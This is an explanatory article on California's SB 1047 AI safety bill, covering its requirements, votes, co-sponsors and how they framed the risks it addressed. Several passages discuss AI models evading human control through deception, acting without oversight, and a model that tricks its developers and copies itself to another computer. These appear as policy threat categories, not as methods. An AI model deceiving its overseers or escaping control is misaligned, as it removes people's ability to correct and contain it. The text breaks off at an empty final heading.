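# How SB 1047's sponsors replaced existential-risk language with concrete mass-casualty harms

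## What was SB 1047, and who was behind it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its "author", and an outside group that helps write and promote it is a "co-sponsor". SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and it had three co-sponsors. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have applied to any AI company that did business in California, wherever its offices were.

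People argued about SB 1047 partly because they disagreed about the kind of danger it addressed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic harm is very large, such as mass deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, but need not threaten humanity as a whole. An engineered virus that killed a million people would be a catastrophic harm, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or left a few survivors who could never rebuild. Wiener and the co-sponsors presented SB 1047 as addressing catastrophic harm, but some opponents saw it as the work of "doomers", a usually dismissive word for people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity.

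### What the final bill required

The bill's duties would have applied to developers of "covered models", not to smaller developers. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a company that further trained someone else's covered model, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

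Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out the tests the developer would run, the safeguards it would apply and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The developer had to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, to guard against "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause such a harm or materially help someone else cause it, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Employees could report concerns to the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner,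 and the developer could not stop or punish them for doing so.

The shutdown requirement, which people often called a "kill switch", covered training runs and copies of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded and were running themselves. The whistleblower protection was broader than the rest of the bill because it let employees report a dangerous model that was too small to be a covered model, even if their employer had broken no law. Developers also had to publish their protocols, except for trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger the public, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which could include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model acting without a user's request.

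Enforcement fell mainly to the Attorney General, who could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model exactly at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Companies that rent out computing power had lesser duties. They had to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model. This applied to clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

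The bill also provided for two public institutions. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations. Its members would have included an open-source developer, someone from the AI industry and an expert on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CalCompute was to be a public computing cluster for research and start-ups, but the bill required only a plan for it, and only if the legislature provided funding.

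### From outline to veto

Wiener had started with an outline, SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, which he introduced in September 2023 as an "intent bill". Such a bill cannot go through the normal legislative process at that point in the year, but lawmakers use it to publish an idea and collect reactions before they write the full text. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office described rules that would require frontier AI companies to test their models for risks from malicious use and unintended consequences, and to tell the state in advance how they would respond to signs of danger. The outline already included CalCompute and the checks on cloud customers, and it promised strong liability for developers who failed to take precautions.

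Wiener justified the bill by pointing to social media, which society had let spread without first weighing the risks. He said that repeating the mistake with AI would have far worse consequences. His office added that the cost of training the most advanced systems had risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so new abilities might appear quickly and without warning.

The supporters quoted in the announcement included Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests and that Wiener had consulted on the bill. Grace, of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, called the harms to expect from uncontrolled development "potentially devastating". Both work among people who routinely discuss existential risk. Yet the announcement, which came before SB 1047 had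 a number, already focused on concrete harms. Its own examples were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack code and a phishing scam against elected officials, and the words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in it.

The full bill followed on 7 February 2024. Wiener said it drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, KQED reported in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. That order had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models' developers must report their safety tests to the federal government. Wiener also pointed out that Congress had passed no general law on AI safety.

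The Senate approved the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The *Bill Texts* page of LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The August amendments, which Wiener made largely to meet industry objections, were the most significant.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the official record in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Wiener's office had announced 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and some later accounts repeat that figure. Assembly members may record votes after the roll closes, and seven ayes and seven noes on SB 1047 came in this way. Without them the count was 41 to 9, with 41 ayes the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat chamber. The majority was probably safer than that count suggests, since seven more supporters then added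 their votes.

Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes on 29 August. Wiener's office gave the vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while other accounts give 30 to 9. The office's count of the Assembly vote had been off by one, so 30 may well be right, though the changes passed on either count.

The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later, arguing mainly that it sorted models by size and ignored how people used them. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto but did not.

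### Wiener and the co-sponsors

Wiener was not an AI specialist. He had made his name in Sacramento on housing, and his best-known technology law was California's net neutrality act of 2018, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. He came to AI safety through his constituents. In 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, he went to gatherings in San Francisco where people who built or studied AI systems discussed what might go wrong with them. These gatherings partly explain why he took up a subject that most legislators still regarded as remote, and why the ideas in SB 294 resembled those safety researchers were already discussing.

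The three co-sponsors had different histories and wanted somewhat different things from the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by researcher Dan Hendrycks. It was interested in the bill's testing and safeguards. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said after the Assembly vote that these would drive safety and innovation, and he stressed the months of negotiation with industry and open-source developers.

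Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in 2020 while at school in California, to fight a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. The group therefore came to SB 1047 from a campaign about unfair decisions by software rather than extinction risk. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, spoke of "proactive governance" and of protecting the public from AI-related harms in general.

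Economic Security California Action cared most about who controls AI. It was part of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power. The California group's director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable", and that the public should decide how a critical technology benefits society. CalCompute fit that aim better than any other part of the bill because it was meant to provide computing power to people outside the large companies.

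So only one of the three sponsors was known for warning about human extinction. The other two could support safety tests and whistleblower protection without holding any view on whether AI might kill everyone, and it would have been odd for either to sponsor a bill written around extinction.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety owed that reputation largely to a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023, four months before Wiener introduced SB 294. According to the statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and technology executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, also signed and later endorsed SB 1047.

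The statement was deliberately short so that people who agreed on little else could sign it. It left out how extinction might happen, how likely it was and what governments should do. It contained no proposal for tests, audits or liability, so a person could sign it and still oppose SB 1047. But it was the best-known thing the Center had done, so when the Center's advocacy arm co-sponsored a bill on AI safety, reporters and opponents had an obvious reason to ask whether the bill was about extinction.

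A developer who tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon runs much the same tests whether the feared attack would kill thousands or billions. A rule meant to prevent the smaller disaster may therefore also lower the chance of the larger one. Someone whose real worry is extinction can support the rule in good faith because of the smaller disaster alone, and so can someone who thinks extinction talk is nonsense.

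Hendrycks's own wording changed over fifteen months. His organisation's earlier sentence was about mitigating the risk of extinction. In the August 2024 press release on the Assembly vote, he said that more powerful models called for "workable solutions to mitigate the risk of critical harm". The similar phrasing may be no more than habit, but "critical harm", the bill's own defined term, had replaced "extinction".

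## How did Wiener and the co-sponsors describe the danger?

Wiener's account of the danger changed little between September 2023 and the veto a year later. He cited weapons and cyberattacks both at the start and at the end. Opponents were calling the bill's supporters doomers, so by July 2024 he was also telling interviewers that he was not one. The Center for AI Safety changed its account more. In April 2024 its written case for the bill still quoted its own sentence about extinction, but by August its advocacy arm was telling reporters that nobody had to believe in a killer AI to support SB 1047.

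### A year of statements

In the 2023 announcement of the outline bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office warned that future models could "lower the barriers to causing large-scale societal harm" through the misuse of biology and chemical weapons. Wiener himself was vaguer, saying that California should not "play catch up when it may be too late". He did not say what it might be too late for, but he mentioned social media next, so he probably meant harms that build up while nobody acts.

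Senator Scott Wiener's office announced SB 1047 in February 2024 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which listed novel biological weapons, cyberattacks and risks to critical infrastructure. The co-sponsors barely described the danger in their statements in the same release. Calvin mentioned AI's "most severe risks" and Revanur "the risks of large-scale AI systems", while Olle talked about a market "dominated by a handful of corporate actors".

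After criticism of the bill spread on social media that spring, Wiener (2024) replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote. He wrote that the bill applied only to "concrete and specific risks of catastrophic harm", which he listed as mass casualties from novel biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or more than $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or from cybercrime. The February release had not given figures.

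On 1 July, Wiener wrote to two prominent opponents, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) dealt mostly with prison, lawsuits and companies leaving the state, and described the danger only in general terms such as "critical harms to society". The next day, NPR host Martínez (2024) suggested to him that people worried more about losing their jobs than about AI enabling nuclear war. Wiener said that other problems, such as algorithmic discrimination, also needed attention, but that people tend to "ignore risk until something terrible happens".

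In an interview with Kelsey Piper of Vox the same month, Wiener complained that some opponents had called the whole subject science fiction and accused anyone focused on safety of belonging to a cult. He said he was excited about AI and added, "I'm not a doomer in any respect."

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, then wrote to Wiener that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones. Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the harms at issue were "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". The word "existential" does not appear in the February release or in either of his open letters, and he seems to have used it here because Lofgren had. He answered her point about ignored risks by explaining that the California legislature usually considers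 proposals one at a time, and he listed nine other bills on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination.

After that, Senator Scott Wiener's office used almost the same wording to list the dangers in its press releases on the Assembly vote, the final Senate vote and the veto: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; chemical, nuclear or biological weapons; and "automated crime".

The co-sponsors described the danger the same way in August. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Calvin said that people did not have to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill. He said biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which the reporter called "relatively banal" by comparison, were reason enough. Gandhi gave similar examples in CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt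 innovation* and said, "These aren't science fiction scenarios." In the week of the Assembly vote, Hendrycks wrote in TIME's *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* that the bill was meant to prevent cyberattacks, engineered viruses and other malicious uses of AI, and he did not use the word "extinction" in the article.

### Setting extinction aside without denying it

Wiener took no side on whether AI might destroy humanity. He told Lofgren that "whatever the debate about" such "Terminator" risks, they "are not the focus of this legislation".

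He had been just as careful six days earlier on the Lawfare podcast. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, asked for his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster for humanity. In the transcript, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said other people's estimates ranged from 1 to 40 percent. He recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15 percent, and remarked "that's still concerning". He gave no figure of his own, said he was not focused on doomsday, and turned to the possibility of someone shutting down the power grid.

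"Not a doomer in any respect" is still compatible with serious concern about existential risk, although it sounds more definite. Someone who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 percent would not be a doomer, but might still think that risk was the most important fact about the technology.

The argument Calvin gave KQED is the best of the group because it lets people support the bill whatever they believe about killer AI. Opponents can't rebut it by mocking "The Terminator." They would have to show that engineered viruses and blackouts are also too unlikely to worry about, or that SB 1047 would do little to prevent them.

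Hendrycks argued in TIME that if the risks really were fictitious, "developers shouldn't fear liability". Wiener told Piper that opponents contradicted themselves when they called catastrophes imaginary and then said they could not possibly be liable for one. Neither argument quite works, because a company can think a disaster very unlikely and still fear a lawsuit over one that it did little to cause. It also has to pay for tests whether or not they find anything. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, brought up cost when Calvin made a similar argument in an interview on 19 August. Calvin replied with a comparison to insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn down. That is a better defence, but it depends on the risk being real, which Hendrycks had hoped to avoid arguing about.

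### Harms that people already know

Wiener explained his choice of examples on the Lawfare podcast. Criminals already try to shut down grids and banking systems, he said, so this was "a very tangible thing that people can get their heads around today", unlike robots taking over and rounding everyone up. The claim is only that AI would make a familiar kind of attack easier or larger, and a legislator who knows nothing about AI can judge how bad that would be.

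The third item on the press releases' list, "automated crime", is a fair abbreviation of the bill's version, but most people who read it will picture software running scams on a criminal's behalf. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the harm as a model acting on its own and doing $500 million or more in damage, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. This was the part of the bill closest to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

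Calvin described the same category differently to Rodriguez, whose podcast has many listeners already worried about advanced AI. He said the bill addressed three kinds of risk: weapons, severe cyberattacks, and AI systems autonomously causing havoc and "evading human control". Nine days later, the press release on the Assembly vote listed the third as "automated crime". This difference is the clearest sign in the sponsors' statements that year that they fitted their wording to the audience. The podcast was public, and Calvin credited all three categories to President Biden's executive order. But someone who read only the press releases would not have learned that the bill's backers were also thinking about AI systems that escape control.

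### Support from outside the AI safety world

The sponsors usually cited federal authorities when they described the danger. Wiener told Lofgren that SB 1047 covered "the same types of risks" as Biden's order. He also cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, which had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern. In February his office had pointed out that it was launching the bill on the same day as NIST's consortium on AI safety. These references let Wiener present the bill as a state-level continuation of federal policy. They also made it harder for critics to dismiss the risks as science fiction, since they would have to say the same about the White House's concerns.

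Support from national-security figures also made the bill harder to dismiss as doomerism, because people don't usually associate generals with that view. The February release quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, who praised the bill for dealing with "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks". In the same release, Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, warned about adversaries stealing a powerful model.

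Not all of this testimony supported the point. NIST's concern about biological weapons was a reason to test for them, but NIST had not endorsed a California law. Weber was worried about theft. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener also quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had told the New York Times that technology companies could not be left to decide the fate of national security "and maybe the fate of the world". She was objecting to private power, and the quotation is odd in a letter where Wiener denies any focus on existential risk.

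The sponsors had a stronger argument in the companies' own promises. The largest developers had made voluntary commitments on safety testing at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Wiener said repeatedly that he was only asking them to do what they had promised, and Calvin told Rodriguez that the bill would turn those promises into law. Even if the bill asked for more than the companies had promised, a company that had agreed to test its models for dangerous abilities could not easily call the danger imaginary.

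In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener cited a technical report by OpenAI and congressional testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, both of which treated weapons as a potential threat. He did not cite the better-known 2023 extinction statement, which the heads of both companies had signed. That statement would have supported the description of the bill that he was trying to correct.

### What AI adds to a search engine

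In his May letter, Wiener said that the bill was about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. He contrasted asking an AI how to make a bomb, which adds little danger because it is something "you can do with a search engine", with using it to design a novel biological weapon, plan its release and avoid being caught. He credited the approach to researchers at Stanford and Princeton.

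Defining the danger as a model making a mass-casualty attack significantly easier removed an easy objection and made the bill look narrower, but it also gave supporters more to prove. It is fairly easy to show that a model can explain something dangerous. To show that it makes an attack significantly easier, supporters would have to compare the result with what a determined person could manage without the model. Wiener admitted that putting the idea into legal language was "a complex and difficult task" and asked readers for suggestions.

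In his May letter, he also conceded that even the most powerful existing models lacked these abilities, that the next generation "probably won't" have them either, and that perhaps no model ever would. This may have reassured developers worried about new duties, but critics who called the risks hypothetical could have quoted it in their own support. It was also hard to reconcile with another passage of the letter, which cited NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and "the godfather of AI himself" for the view that such risks could appear "very soon".

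By August Wiener's emphasis had shifted, and he told Lofgren that the leading models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". He cited a Bloomberg report from earlier that month and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. The new reporting may explain part of the change. But Wiener also had reason to play down the danger in May, when he was trying to calm developers who feared the bill would burden them, and to stress it in August, when he was trying to persuade a member of Congress who thought it speculative.

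### One accident could damage the whole industry

The sponsors also presented the danger as a business problem. In his May letter, Wiener cited Cruise, a self-driving car company that had stopped operating after a single collision destroyed public trust in it. He argued that a catastrophe caused by AI would do the same to every AI product. In the July letter to Y Combinator and a16z, he added that if trust collapsed, the industry might lose its "license to experiment", which would be "a very bad result for humanity". By this he meant that humanity might have to do without AI.

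Hendrycks spent most of his TIME article arguing that modest early rules would protect AI from what had happened to nuclear power and social media. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, he wrote, regulators overhauled safety standards, costs rose and the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for thirty years, leaving the country more dependent on coal and oil. In 2010, 67 percent of American adults who used social media thought its effects were mostly positive, but by the time he was writing, 64 percent of Americans viewed it negatively. Calvin told Rodriguez that if lawmakers waited for a horrific catastrophe, the resulting rules would probably be far less considerate of companies than SB 1047.

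This argument suited an audience of investors and engineers because it appealed only to their concern for their own future. But Hendrycks admitted that stricter rules might not have prevented Three Mile Island, and if they would not have, the accident is weak evidence for early regulation. An opponent of the bill could even draw the opposite lesson, since by Hendrycks's own account the rules made nuclear power expensive.

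The Cruise collision and Three Mile Island were also smaller than the accidents SB 1047 was written to address. Neither killed anyone, so at most they show that small accidents can ruin an industry. The argument about losing public trust could not apply to extinction either, because no public would be left.

### Where existential risk did come up

The clearest exception to this careful wording is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, which printed the co-sponsors' arguments for the bill. The Center for AI Safety quoted its own 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". It also quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the need to check whether new systems could "replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm". Two months after the launch, a co-sponsor was still citing extinction in a public, official document as a reason to pass SB 1047.

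Existential risk was evidently a respectable reason to regulate AI in Sacramento that April. The committee's staff went further than the Center had, writing that regulation was especially urgent because of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". They also quoted a question from a 2023 open letter about whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. When Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the threats as imaginary, the staff answered with the extinction statement. They also reminded senators that the legislature had endorsed a set of AI principles in 2018, including one that describes the risks as "potentially catastrophic or existential".

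Of the bill's author and three co-sponsors, only the Center brought up extinction, so it alone had existential-risk language to replace. In his statement in the analysis, Wiener mentioned medicine, wildfire forecasting and the lessons of social media, and asked for guardrails that would not compromise "safety or security". Encode Justice wrote about testing and cybersecurity, and Economic Security California Action wrote about Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlling the cloud.

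There is little evidence that Senator Scott Wiener ever used existential-risk language. His 2023 announcement quoted Katja Grace as saying that AI development was "poised to fuel its own acceleration". The idea that AI will speed up AI research is central to many arguments about extinction, but the words were Grace's, although Wiener's office chose to print them. His office's response to the veto quoted him complaining about companies whose decisions affect "the future of the planet" and hoping to act "before a catastrophe occurs". Politicians say this sort of thing about many subjects, and neither remark commits him to a view on human extinction.

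Gandhi came closer to discussing existential risk in CalMatters. He attacked "effective accelerationists", a Silicon Valley faction that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, for dreaming of a world "where technology replaces humans". He presented the end of humanity as something opponents hoped for, without saying that he feared it himself. Supporters with no official role could be more direct. After the veto, the blogger Scott Alexander described the bill in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* as a way to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes".

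None of the sponsors announced that they had decided to stop mentioning extinction. The timing suggests that they were responding to the campaign against the bill. The Center's quotation about extinction dates from April, and the explicit disclaimers date from July and August, when that campaign peaked.

One of those disclaimers went too far. In TIME, Hendrycks wrote that SB 1047 "wasn't drafted by Big Tech or those focused on distant future scenarios". Yet in the same article he said that Wiener had asked the Center's advocacy arm for technical suggestions, and Calvin told Rodriguez that the co-sponsors had helped turn the outline into detailed legislation. Hendrycks's sentence is true only if "distant" is read strictly. He may well have meant it that way, since he also cited a warning from Anthropic that serious risks could emerge within one to three years. But a reader who didn't know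 about the extinction statement would have been misled about who helped write the bill.

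## What counted as a catastrophe in the bill's text?

The dangers that Wiener and the co-sponsors listed in speeches and press releases matched the bill's definition of "critical harm". A developer's main duties depended on that definition, which covered four kinds of harm and did not mention extinction.

### The four kinds of harm

Under the California Legislature's final text, a harm was critical only if it fell into one of four categories and a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had caused or "materially enabled" it.

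The weapons category covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that resulted in mass casualties. Financial damage did not count toward this category. If a radiological bomb hurt almost nobody but made a business district unusable and cost $20 billion to clean up, the state would have had to rely on the catch-all category at the end of the list.

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The model had to carry out the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so a general explanation of how power grids work would not have qualified. Infrastructure was critical if losing it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". An attack on Florida's grid therefore probably would not have counted under this category, even though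 the bill applied to developers based anywhere.

The category for autonomous crime also required either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct had to result in death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property. The conduct also had to be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill did not specify how a court should compare a model's behaviour with a crime that depends on a person's state of mind.

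The bill's final category was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It set no numerical threshold of its own, so a court would have had to judge severity by comparison with the other three categories.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The most important exclusion was for harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. The second was for harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially added to the software's ability to do harm. For example, a hacker's toolkit might use a chatbot only to translate its menus. The third was for harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. According to an unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently by supporters, judges would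 apply this last exclusion by asking whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Wiener introduced the bill in February as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It required developers to determine whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use it to cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The text also used "critical harm", but only as a label for those harms. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the same definition of "hazardous capability".

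The main rewrite came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the committee complained that the bill alternated between the two terms, and it proposed amendments that kept only "critical harm". Wiener accepted them. The thresholds changed as follows.

| Kind of harm | February text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
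| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| Crime by a model acting on its own | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| Other harms | Comparable severity | Comparable severity |

Under the February text, a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 2,000 people but did just $100 million in damage would have counted only through the catch-all. The June amendments covered such an attack directly.

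The committee also removed the "significantly more difficult" test. Its staff warned that under this test the bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". Wiener and the sponsors told the staff that they had meant to exempt only information people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The staff called the exclusion imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The final text largely fixed that problem by requiring the information to be available from a source other than a covered model.

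The rewrite also changed how the bill linked a model to a disaster. The February definition treated a model as a tool people could use to do harm, although its list also included crimes by a model acting on its own. From June, the definition expressly covered harms that a model "caused", and mass deaths caused by an autonomous model counted even if the financial damage was small. The bill's text therefore covered "Terminator" scenarios somewhat better just before the sponsors began publicly disclaiming them. The committee was mostly responsible for this change, but Wiener agreed to it.

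Lawmakers revised the autonomous-crime category more than any other. In February it covered any conduct that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did it. By 5 June it covered only conduct that caused bodily harm, theft or harm to property and would violate the code if a human did it with the state of mind the crime required. The committee then narrowed the category to "a serious or violent felony". That would have excluded most fraud, because California's lists of such felonies consist mainly of crimes like murder, robbery and arson. The final wording, in place by 22 August, included fraud again.

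A smaller change in August affected the whole definition by replacing "enable" with "materially enable", so trivial help from a model would no longer have been enough (successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, 2024).

### Where did $500 million come from?

The figure was the same in February and August, and lawmakers said very little about it. In its April analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the required "level of potential carnage" substantial but did not explain the number in discussing the definition. The Assembly committee did not explain it in June either. Wiener mentioned the figure at the 18 June hearing, and nobody asked him where it came from, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The sponsors may have explained it at another hearing or in private.

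The number probably served to keep ordinary cybercrime out of the bill, and any high round figure would have done that. Without such a threshold, a minor break-in at a water company would have counted as a critical harm if a developer's model had helped with it.

The Future of Life Institute, a prominent supporter of the bill, criticised its $500 million damage threshold. The nonprofit, which had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, told the Senate committee that the threshold was "remarkably high" and extremely hard to assess in early testing. A test can show whether a model finds a flaw in a power company's software, but not whether the resulting blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. The institute wanted lawmakers to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime and to count property damage in the weapons category,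 but they made neither change.

At the June hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that nobody had directly raised an objection with her to the definition of critical harm. She was probably thinking of the bill's opponents, who concentrated on liability and the duties to test models and build in a way to shut them down. Their silence on the definition is evidence that the choice of harms was relatively uncontroversial, though it does not show that they thought AI was likely to cause those harms.

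Some supporters misstated the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) applied the $500 million test to weapons as well, while the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* left out mass casualties for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. At the hearing, Wiener made his bill sound broader than it was by describing the harms as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons "or harm exceeding $500 million", without saying that the bill counted such damage only if it came about in certain ways.

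### "Mass casualties" never got a number

None of the February, April, June or final texts specified how many people "mass casualties" meant, and the final text did not define the phrase. Casualties ordinarily include the injured as well as the dead, but that leaves open whether ten people would be enough or a thousand would be needed.

The bill's lack of a numerical threshold for mass casualties probably mattered little for biological weapons, because a developer worried about an engineered virus is already thinking about thousands of deaths. It mattered more for crimes committed by autonomous models. If a model controlling vehicles deliberately killed twelve people, the developer and the Attorney General could have disagreed in good faith about whether a critical harm had occurred, and a court would have had to decide. Later laws specified a number of deaths and injuries.

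The final text also left "damage" undefined, so it was unclear whether the term covered only the cost of repairs or also the wages and sales people lost during a blackout. For a large attack, the answer could easily determine whether the total reached $500 million.

### The legislative findings

SB 1047's findings, which set out the legislature's reasons for acting, did not mention extinction or use the terms "existential" or "loss of control". They would have been a natural place for such language, since findings impose no duties. The relevant finding said that AI might be used to create "novel threats to public safety and security", and gave weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons as examples. This wording was identical in February and August, so the sponsors did not remove any existential-risk language from the findings during the campaign over the bill.

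The phrase closest to a mention of runaway AI is an opening condition, "if not properly subject to human controls". The phrase applies to the future development of AI, and the threats that follow are all weapons, so it more naturally means rules and safeguards imposed on developers, though a reader worried about runaway AI might take it as a reference to that risk.

The bill's text does not mention extinction, but the Assembly committee's staff did on the first two pages of their June analysis. They opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, then quoted it to sum up the bill's purpose. They wrote that the amended bill would give the state a strong way to oversee AI systems that might escape control, "potentially resulting in human extinction".

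### The three risks in Biden's order

The list closely follows President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified three national-security risks in the order's definition of the models it addressed (CNAS, 2023). A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

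Wiener told the June hearing that only "some aspects of the bill" followed the order, without saying which. The list of harms was almost certainly one of them, since its categories appear in the same sequence and Calvin also traced them to the order. The order's definition describes what a model can do and sets no minimum harm, but the bill required deaths or damage on a certain scale. For cyberattacks, the order covered "a wide range of potential targets", while the bill covered only critical infrastructure unless the model was acting on its own.

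The concern about evading human control changed most, probably because a court could not easily have measured it. A model that deceives its supervisors may be dangerous before it has injured anyone or destroyed anything, but a state bill enforced through lawsuits needed a harm that a judge could recognise. Criminal law already lists many such harms, so the drafters kept the idea of a model acting without effective supervision, dropped the deception, and asked whether the model had done something that would be a crime if a human did it. The resulting category was broader than the order's in that a model left unattended by its owner could qualify without deceiving anyone. It was also narrower, because a model that tricked its developers and copied itself to another computer would not have caused a critical harm until serious damage followed. The developer might still have had to report the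 escape as a safety incident.

SB 1047 copied the executive order's ideas into its own list of harms, so the order's later rescission would not have changed what critical harm meant in California. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Four invented incidents

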